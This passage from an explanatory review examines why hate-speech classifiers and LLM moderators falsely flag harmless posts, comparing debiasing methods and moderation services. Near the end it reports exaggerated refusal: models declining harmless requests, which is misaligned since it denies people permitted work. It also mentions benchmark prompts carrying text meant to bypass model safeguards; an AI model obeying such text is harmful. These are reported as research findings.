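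The biggest loss was on the Davidson corpus, where the classifier Cardiff-RoBERTa fell from 90.8 to 84.6. Antypas and Camacho-Collados released this model after training it on their 13 datasets, which include Davidson. Its original score was therefore partly in-domain, and some of the loss may come from weakening what it had learned about that corpus in particular.

Generated text has its own skews. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites work showing that models tend not to write some kinds of abuse, so those kinds can be missing from the data. In *PersonaHate*, the share of prompts that produced usable text ranged from 12% for Claude-3-Haiku to 99% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judges labelled 18.7% of Llama's texts hateful, compared with 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. The training set balances groups and labels, but unless it also balances the generating models,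 a classifier could associate GPT-4o-mini's style with harmless text.

The dataset is also balanced only across identity groups. Its harmless texts are opinions about these groups too, so it contains few ordinary posts about sport or hobbies. The published results do not include a false positive rate on those posts.

The same procedure can quickly produce texts on other subjects. With 540 generated texts on six newer subjects of hate, including vaccines and masks, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on a benchmark about those subjects rose from 61.0 to 76.7. Researchers could generate harmless posts about football or chess in the same way once they know that those subjects cause false alarms.

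## Correcting the training method

Training normally minimises the classification loss, which measures how far a classifier's scores are from the human labels. Researchers can leave the corpus as it is and change the loss, for example by adding a penalty for relying on suspect words. When they test such methods, they often report only F1 or AUC, which can improve even when false alarms increase.

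### Penalising suspect words

Deleting topic words, as Wiegand and colleagues did with the Waseem corpus, takes them away from the classifier completely. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, kept the words and added a penalty to the classification loss L′:

L = L′ + α × the sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in a post

Here φ(w) is the importance of the word w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate φ(w), a program masks the word and records how much the hate score drops, then averages this drop over versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. The penalty therefore depends on the word's effect apart from its neighbours. If "women" raised the score by 2 in any context, a penalty with α = 0.1 would add 0.4 to the loss. If it raised the score only next to "can't drive",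 its average effect and the penalty would both be close to zero.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and penalised the model for relying on 25 words for groups, such as "muslim" and "women". They then tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words, assuming that none were hateful. The published precision and recall imply the false positive rates on Gab.

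| Training | Hate caught on Gab | False positive rate on Gab | False positive rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 9% | 22% |
| Listed words deleted | 60% | 9% | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69% | 9% | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69% | 12% | 10% |

Deleting the words reduced false alarms on news as much as the strong penalty did, but the classifier missed more hate. The strong penalty avoided that loss but caused more false alarms on Gab itself, possibly because the classifier began relying on other shortcuts. With the penalty, "poisoned" and "accusing" had more influence on its decisions, as one would hope, but so did "stayed".

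Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment. The weak penalty lowered the false positive rate on news from 30% to 25% for classifiers trained on Gab posts. The strong penalty raised it from 8% to 9% for those trained on Stormfront posts, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had seen it fall from 8% to 5%. Results varied by several points between runs, so neither change in the replication is clearly an effect of the penalty.

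### Finding the words during training

A list of identity words does not include topic words such as "football". *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) also uses a word list to reduce bias, and warns that an incomplete list can create new bias.

*Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's own mistakes to build the list of words to penalise. The method needs about 1,000 labelled posts from the target corpus, on which the classifier will be used. After each pass through the training data, it looks for words that contributed strongly to false alarms on those posts but not to correct detections. It keeps the words that are also among the 500 most associated with hate in the training corpus, and penalises them during the next pass. It treats missed abuse in the same way, using words associated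 with harmless posts.

When the classifier was trained on the Waseem corpus, the words that led to false alarms included "feminist", "female" and "sweden", while "chinese" and "lesbian" were among those that led to missed abuse. Most of the racist tweets were missing from this copy of the corpus, so words about race occurred mainly in harmless tweets. The method can therefore find subjects that the classifier associates with harmless text as well as those it associates with abuse.

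Bose and colleagues tested all six pairings of the Waseem corpus, HatEval and the corpus from *Learning from the Worst*, and found small gains. Macro-averaged F1 rose from 57.3 for ordinary BERT to between 58.4 and 58.9, depending on how they measured a word's importance. A fixed list of identity words gave 57.6 to 58.8, and combining the list with the new method gave at most 59.0. The study reports only F1, so it does not show whether false alarms became rarer overall, but it gives examples of corrected ones, such as a harmless sentence about young women with cancer.

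In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested such penalties on Civil Comments and Jigsaw data and measured how much false positive rates differed between groups. None of the other remedies they tried with BERT helped consistently. Swapping group names in the training data, for instance, raised the false positive gap for race from 0.5 to 5.9. Penalties worked more reliably, but they most consistently narrowed the gap between groups in missed abuse. They did not test whether these gains carried over to another corpus.

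They also found that after training with a penalty, the measure used in the penalty can miss bias that remains. Some penalties used attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different words. After training with these penalties, attention became much less useful for finding biased predictions, while masking words still worked well. Anyone checking a corrected classifier should therefore use a different measure from the one in the penalty.

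*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains the model to attend to words that annotators marked as decisive. In one example, ordinary BERT paid most attention to "you", while the retrained model focused on "hate" and "all". The method needs no list of shortcuts, but people have to mark the decisive words in the training posts.

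### Giving less weight to easy examples

Another method trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, applied it to the Founta corpus. Their biased model saw only how many words from a list a tweet contained. The main model, RoBERTa, saw the whole tweet. With two classes, the method combines their predictions as follows:

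combined log-odds = main model's log-odds + g × biased model's log-odds

Training adjusts the main model and the factor g so that the combined prediction matches the label. Researchers discard the biased model after training. Suppose g is 1, the main model still gives both labels equal probability, and the biased model gives every tweet with a swear word a 95% chance of being abusive. If such a tweet is abusive, the combined prediction is off by only 0.05, so the main model learns little from it. The main model learns a lot more from a friendly tweet with a swear word, because the combined prediction is off by 0.95.

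Zhou and colleagues measured false positives on tweets from the same corpus.

| Training | F1, abusive class | False positive rate, tweets with swearing | False positive rate, tweets with neutral identity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 65% | 10% |
| Biased model sees swear words | 85.6 | 44% | 14% |
| Biased model sees swear words, slurs and identity words | 86.9 | 45% | 11% |
| Hardest third of the data only | 92.6 | 62% | 6% |

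Training with the biased model reduced false alarms on swearing, but F1 dropped and false alarms on identity words did not fall. Zhou and colleagues also tested the classifiers out of domain, on 3,000 handwritten sentences whose toxic examples contain almost no swearing. The method raised F1 on these sentences, but every classifier still did poorly.

Correcting topic bias would require the biased model to use only a tweet's topics as input. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, but the biased model could be a classifier that uses only topic mixtures, like the one Bose and colleagues built in 2021.

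The last row of the table shows a simpler method, which keeps the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. It needs no word list and reduced false alarms on identity words without lowering F1. But an example can also be hard because its label is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues found many labelling errors in this corpus. For tweets in African-American English, correcting suspect labels lowered the false positive rate from 16.8% to 12.7%, more than any of their other methods.

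Difficulty scores can themselves depend on shortcuts. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a study not specific to abuse, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) argue that common scores largely reflect misleading features. They propose scoring the difficulty of relevant and misleading features separately. Ravuru and Srivastava instead use the patterns they detected to divide the training texts into groups of equal size. For "football", the four groups would be abusive and harmless posts, each with and without the word. They also include JTT (Just Train Twice), which needs no groups. It trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

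### Hiding where a post came from

Adversarial training tries to remove information from the classifier's internal representation of a post. A second model, the discriminator, tries to guess from that representation which corpus the post came from. The part of the classifier that produces the representation, the encoder, minimises

L = L(abuse) − λ × L(source)

where L(abuse) is the error in predicting the label, L(source) is the discriminator's error, and λ sets the balance. The encoder therefore gains when the discriminator guesses badly. To hide subjects instead, researchers would have the discriminator guess a post's topic.

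In the 2022 comparison by Bose and colleagues, one adversarial method, BERT-AAD, had an average macro F1 of 55.2, while a version of BERT given only further training on the same unlabelled target posts scored 58.1. The effect depended heavily on the direction of transfer. The adversarial method raised F1 from 43.5 to 53.0 when transferring from the Waseem corpus to the *Learning from the Worst* corpus, but lowered it from 61.4 to 48.3 in the other direction. The comparison did not report false positives.

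Different rates of abuse may explain part of the loss. About 54% of the posts in the *Learning from the Worst* corpus are hateful, compared with 27% in this copy of the Waseem corpus. If the representation hid the source perfectly, the classifier would flag the same share of posts in both corpora, so its error rates on the two would add up to at least 27 percentage points. Likewise, a representation that hid the topic completely would force the classifier to flag every topic equally often, even if some attract more abuse. The difference in abuse rates cannot explain all of the loss, though, because it is the same in both directions and one direction improved.

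### Separating motive from style

Causal representation learning starts from a diagram of how a post comes to be written. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called CADET. In its diagram, a writer's motivation, target and style together produce the text, and the platform and its wider context influence all three. CADET tries to split RoBERTa's representation of a post into motivation, target, style and context, and gives the final classifier only the motivation part.

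Its loss has nine terms, of which the main ones are

L = 2 L(hate) + 0.5 L(target) + L(style) + L(adv) + 3 L(orth) + 0.5 L(cf) + …

The first three terms measure errors in predicting the label, the target group and whether the style is explicit or implicit. L(adv) is an adversarial term that keeps information about the context out of the other parts, and L(orth) pushes the four parts to carry different information. L(cf) penalises any change in the prediction when the model switches the style from explicit to implicit. In the published equations, this switch leaves the motivation part unchanged, so L(cf) would always be zero. Yet removing L(cf) lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test, so the program probably does something that the equations omit.

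Zhao and colleagues trained models on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate in four corpora. The average F1 was 0.82 for CADET, 0.70 for HateWATCH, an earlier causal method, and 0.59 for BERT. They reported precision but not false positive rates. On one corpus, AbuseEval, BERT's precision was 0.14, so it flagged about six harmless posts for every abusive one. CADET's precision was 0.68, or about one harmless post for every two abusive ones.

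These tests change the style of the hate, but the training and test posts appear to come from the same corpus each time, so the tests provide little evidence about a change of subject. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite explicit hateful posts as implicit ones, and CADET again scored highest. They also made harmless rewrites to check that the models did not flag every rewritten text, but left these out of the published scores.

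### Adapting to the target platform

If researchers know where a classifier will be used, they can train it further on posts from that platform. *Self-Train, Then Buy* tests this with six transfers between the Davidson corpus, HatEval and HateXplain. It first trains BERT on one corpus. The language model Llama 3 then labels posts from the target corpus, and BERT trains on the posts whose labels Llama gives a probability of at least 85%. People can also label some of the target posts, replacing Llama's labels. The table gives the average AUC when the posts for human labelling are chosen at random.

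| Labels from the target corpus | Without Llama's labels | With Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 human labels | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 2,000 human labels | 0.891 | 0.899 |

BERT could not replace Llama as the labeller. When BERT trained on its own confident predictions, the average AUC fell to 0.647, perhaps because this reinforced the shortcuts it had already learned.

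The study does not report false positive rates, which may be high. On HateXplain, 35% of Llama's confident labels were wrong, and in 99% of those errors, Llama marked a harmless post as hateful. BERT could learn to make the same mistake, and AUC would not reveal it if the scores of all posts rose together.

A classifier adapted to one sample may also fail on another. With 2,000 human labels, one version of the method scored about 0.87 on tweets held back from HatEval's training data, but only 0.66 to 0.68 on HatEval's official test set. The mismatch between these two sets, which also affected the classifiers of Bourgeade and colleagues, may explain the drop.

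Unlabelled posts helped less. In the 2022 study by Bose and colleagues, further training BERT to predict missing words in target posts raised F1 from 57.3 to 58.1. Adding their word penalty raised F1 to between 59.6 and 60.8.

Unlabelled posts can also show where adaptation is most needed. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) compares platforms by the overlap in their vocabulary and by a standard measure of how easily a program can tell their posts apart. Xiaohongshu, which was absent from the training corpus, differed from it the most. But adaptation can make a classifier worse at its original task. Ren and colleagues include this loss, known as forgetting, in their comparison.

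### Giving the classifier more topic information

In 2021, Bose and colleagues gave the classifier topic information instead of hiding it. They trained a 15-topic model on each of three corpora (HatEval, Waseem, and Davidson) and supplied each tweet's topic mixture alongside HateBERT's representation of the tweet. Across six transfers from one corpus to another, the average macro-averaged F1 rose from 60.0 to 61.5. Replacing the topic mixtures with random numbers gave 59.4, so the gain did not come just from a larger model.

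The biggest improvement, from 59.8 to 64.8, came from training on the Waseem corpus and testing on Davidson. The published counts show what changed:

| Classifier | Abusive tweets caught | Benign tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 1,267 of 2,090 (61%) | 47 of 387 (12%) |
| HateBERT with topics | 1,556 of 2,090 (74%) | 73 of 387 (19%) |

Bose and colleagues call the number of correctly classified benign tweets similar, but false alarms rose by more than half. At the same rates, a platform where 1% of posts are abusive would catch about 14 more abusive posts and flag 665 more harmless ones per 10,000 posts. Benign tweets in the Davidson corpus contain unusually many slurs and swear words, so the increase in false alarms could be smaller on other data.

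Only the combined classifier caught a tweet complaining that women were too proud to cook. The topic model linked the tweet to two Waseem topics, sexism in sports and the cooking show. These topics helped because they resembled the subject of the abuse, but the model could assign similar topics to a harmless tweet about women on a cooking show.

### When the subject is part of the abuse

Removing topic information takes useful evidence away from the classifier when the subject is the target of the abuse. Kennedy and colleagues quote a Gab post that repeats Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa and adds that he was telling the truth. Without the names, nobody could tell whom the post demeans. The loss matters most for implicit abuse, which contains no explicit insult for the classifier to detect instead. Adversarial training could cause the same problem, because a classifier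 cannot distinguish "women can't drive" from "toddlers can't drive" if its representation of the text contains no information about the subject.

Deleting or penalising an incidental word such as "football" is less risky, because any abuse it helped to catch came with false alarms. The penalty that Kennedy and colleagues designed still lets the classifier use words like "women" in combination with other words, which may be why it preserved recall on Gab when deletion did not.

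## Whether large language models share the problem

A large language model can moderate posts without learning from labelled ones. A moderator can prompt it with the platform's policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Developers can also fine-tune a large language model on a labelled corpus, as researchers do with BERT, to produce an ordinary classifier built on a bigger model.

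### What prompting changes

Both causes of false alarms remain when a large language model is fine-tuned, because the training corpus still determines which subjects occur mostly in abusive posts and how few subjects the benign posts cover. A larger model starts with more knowledge of language, but the LLaMA-3-8B classifiers of Bokaei and colleagues were still less accurate on other corpora.

A large language model can be prompted to detect abuse without a labelled corpus, so it cannot pick up topic bias from one. Unfamiliar topics should rarely mislead it, because its training data includes a great deal of ordinary text about subjects such as football, chess and gardening. But it may still associate a group with hostility if much of the training text about that group was hostile. Developers also train chat models on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and these examples can be as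 skewed as any abuse corpus. Developers rarely publish them, so outsiders have to look for the skew in the models' answers.

A written policy could also reduce task formulation bias, since changing the definition of abuse only requires changing the prompt. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested this on four prompted models, using 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each filled in with the names of seven groups. One of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

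The definition does not include immigration status, and Hy4 followed it closely on this point. Its gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations included the point that immigrants were not on the list. A policy can therefore change a model's decisions without retraining, but the model may apply it unevenly.

### Harmless text about groups

In the same study, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. However, HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these accounted for eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people. On harmless templates that were identical for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.8. Most other differences in false positive rates also shrank towards zero. There were only 96 of these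 shared templates, so a single error changes a group's rate by about one point, and the test could miss a small bias.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) covered more subjects. It scored 318,750 positive sentences about 125 groups, including occupations and interest groups such as animal rights activists. For sentences without slurs, the average hate score on a scale from 0 to 1 was generally below 0.02 for the prompted models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 0.1 for Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. These averages are not false positive rates, because an average of 0.02 could mean that a model gave 2% of the sentences the maximum score and the rest zero, or that it gave every sentence 0.02.

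Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, make it possible to compare all three kinds of detector on the same texts. Six older language models had written about 7,800 texts concerning 34 identity groups, and people had labelled them as hateful or not. The published results imply these error rates:

| Detector | Type | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
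|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted model | 18% | 8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Commercial service | 16% | 15% |
| Perspective | Commercial service | 23% | 13% |
| TweetHate | Fine-tuned classifier | 11% | 18% |

GPT-5-mini missed less hate than TweetHate but flagged more harmless text, as a classifier with a lower threshold would. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 87% and 86%. The comparison slightly favours the other three detectors, because Becker and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave those detectors the best F1 on these texts. Some of the harmless texts also contain swearing, so the 18% does not measure topic bias alone.

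The closest evidence on unfamiliar subjects is the GitHub test by Rahman and colleagues, in which a large language model produced no false positives. None of these studies ran a prompted model on the football tweets or the chess comments, although this would be an easy and direct check.

### Topics that accompany false alarms

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for topic bias in prompted models. All eleven models they tested flagged harmless comments more often if the comments contained offensive terms. But about half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments without such terms. These comments made up 76% to 95% of the harmless comments in the three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged comments without offensive terms, such as "Yes you are."

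A comment that short has no obvious topic, so Wang and colleagues asked the model to imagine who had written it and in what situation. They then used text embeddings to test whether the imagined situation was closer to a given topic than the comment itself was. For each topic they calculated, in effect,

I = share of comments where the situation is closer − share where the comment is closer

ΔI = I for false alarms − I for harmless comments that the model passed

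Suppose the imagined situation is closer to politics for 80% of the false alarms and 65% of the comments the model passed. The two indices are 0.6 and 0.3, so ΔI is 0.3. A positive value means the model brings in politics more often when it raises a false alarm than when it passes a comment.

Debate, conspiracy and politics had strongly positive values for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B. Healthcare and the workplace had weakly positive values, and education had a negative value. GPT-4 Turbo raised fewer false alarms than the other two models, but its false alarms showed a stronger topic pattern.

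This pattern is only indirect evidence, because a model may generate a political quarrel as the setting for a comment even if politics hadn't affected its decision to flag it. Many of the topics also came from situations generated for false alarms, which tends to raise ΔI. The study's other experiment is more convincing. Adding a topic cue before a comment changed the false positive rate, so topics affect the models' decisions. This effect can be reasonable, since "Can you read?" is more likely to be an insult in a political argument than at an optician's.

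### Splitting the judgement into ten questions

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) combine prompting with labelled data. They ask a language model ten yes-or-no questions about each post, rather than whether it is hate speech. The first two are whether the text targets someone because of a protected characteristic and whether it is hostile. Three more cover slurs, dehumanising language and blaming a group for society's problems. Another three cover calls for discrimination, threats or wishes of harm, and encouragement of violence. The last two are whether the writer endorses the message rather than quoting or mocking it, and whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked.

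Each question has its own prompt, with an explanation and a few examples, and the model answers it without seeing its other answers. The ten answers are recorded as zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. A decision tree then learns from a labelled corpus which combinations to flag. In one case, the model found dehumanising language and a slur that the writer endorsed, but no threat and no blame for society's problems. About 60% of the training posts that reached the same endpoint in the tree were hateful, so the tree flagged the post.

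The tree's only input is the ten answers, which limits both causes of false alarms. If it were trained on the Waseem corpus, the word "football" could affect its output only by changing an answer. A harmless post about gardening should get "no" to almost every question, whatever subjects the benign training posts covered. Skewed training data could still affect the tree. For example, if nearly every training post aimed at a protected group were hateful, the tree might treat a "yes" to the first question as enough to label a post hateful. In practice, the trees relied little on that question and mostly on those about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and encouragement of violence.

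The language model can still give wrong answers. It counted "lunatics" as a slur in a post about policing, Muslims and a Pride parade, and the tree flagged the post. The corpus labels the post harmless, but Girón and colleagues argue that the flag was correct. A chess comment about white attacking black could cause a similar error if the model took the colours to mean people.

They compared the checklist with fine-tuning on eight language models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each version on one corpus and tested it on that corpus and four others. The table averages the published AUCs over the eight models and adds fine-tuned BERT for comparison.

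| Training corpus | Same corpus: checklist | Same corpus: fine-tuned | Other corpora: checklist | Other corpora: fine-tuned | Other corpora: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better on the training corpus. On other corpora the two methods were often close, and the checklist had the higher average in eight of the 24 pairings of model and training corpus. Its largest lead was with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on HateXplain, which scored 0.90 with the checklist and 0.66 with fine-tuning. The smallest model did badly with the checklist, probably because it could not answer the questions reliably.

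Girón and colleagues call the checklist more robust, mainly because it has a higher ratio of AUC on other corpora to AUC on the training corpus. But a low AUC on the training corpus also raises this ratio. When the 24-billion-parameter model was trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the ratio was 107% with the checklist and 100% with fine-tuning, but fine-tuning had the higher AUC on the other corpora (0.910 against 0.897).

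On nearly every dataset, models with at least three billion parameters also did better with the checklist than when asked directly whether a post was hateful. But the direct question came without examples or a decision tree, so splitting the judgement may not explain the whole gain.

The study reports no false positive rates by subject, so its AUCs don't show whether the checklist reduces topic bias. Overall F1 doesn't isolate topic bias either. *Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) tested how well models predict the labels that people from particular backgrounds would give a post. Prompted GPT-5 had an F1 of 70.6, compared with about 76 for BERT fine-tuned on the same corpus. GPT-5 could have scored lower because it flagged harmless posts on contentious subjects, missed hate, or misjudged how those people would respond.

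*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) addresses ambiguous words by giving the model a vocabulary that describes both the harmless and the offensive meanings of derogatory terms. The model decides which meaning a post uses. A second prompt looks for attacks on groups without using the vocabulary, and the system flags a post if either check does. The vocabulary can therefore catch more abuse, but it cannot cancel a false alarm from the second check.

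### Refusing a request and flagging a post

Exaggerated refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. This error differs from labelling a harmless post as abusive, although a word associated with harm could cause both.

Refusals can distort a moderation test. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless posts, flags 30 and refuses to judge 50. If researchers drop the refusals, the false positive rate is 30 in 950, or 3.2%. If a platform treats every refusal as a flag, the rate is 8%.

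In the study by Fasching and Lelkes, Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing pejorative terms, which makes its results harder to interpret. Liartis and colleagues replaced the standard Llama-3.1-8B because its safeguards were too restrictive. When a model refused or gave no clear answer, Girón and colleagues had their program add the opening tag of the expected answer and choose "Yes" or "No" according to which the model assigned the higher probability.

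Becker and colleagues' data also show why refusal rates should be interpreted carefully. They sent GPT-5-nano 1,836 requests to write about identity groups, half of them for positive or neutral text. It declined 1,521, so at least 603 of the requests it declined were for harmless text. But two-thirds of all the requests included extra text meant to bypass the model's safeguards. The model answered 315 requests, close to the 306 that asked for harmless text without this addition, so the extra text probably caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. The related GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, failed to give a valid label for only 29 of about 7,800 texts.

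### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service and cannot inspect the model or its training data. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services in 2024 on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives their false positive rates.

| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
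|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% | 8% | 44% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% | 58% | 77% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16% | 20% | 61% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6% | 17% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 3% | 42% | 22% |

ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements about groups, and SBIC contains posts collected to study stereotypes. Every service did worst on HateXplain, whose posts were sampled by keyword and tend to contain charged language even when they are harmless.

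Error rates also varied by subject. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although 200 of them were harmless. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, or 93%, compared with 39% of the harmless texts in the whole dataset.

Hartmann and colleagues also replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24, and the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. They suspect that the services' training data contained "gay" mostly in hateful posts, which would be the first route to a false alarm. When they read a sample of false alarms, they attributed between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) to an identity word in an otherwise neutral statement. Many others involved slurs, factual descriptions or replies to hate speech.

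Becker and colleagues found a similar problem with Perspective in 2026. Among texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful ones and 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. The problem disappeared when they used the original study's results, so they blamed their own choice of thresholds. The count is also doubtful, because their machine-written datasets contain at most 486 texts about any one group.

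Researchers have little time left to check this result. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, partly because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Researchers will then be unable to rerun it on old test sets or try it on new subjects.
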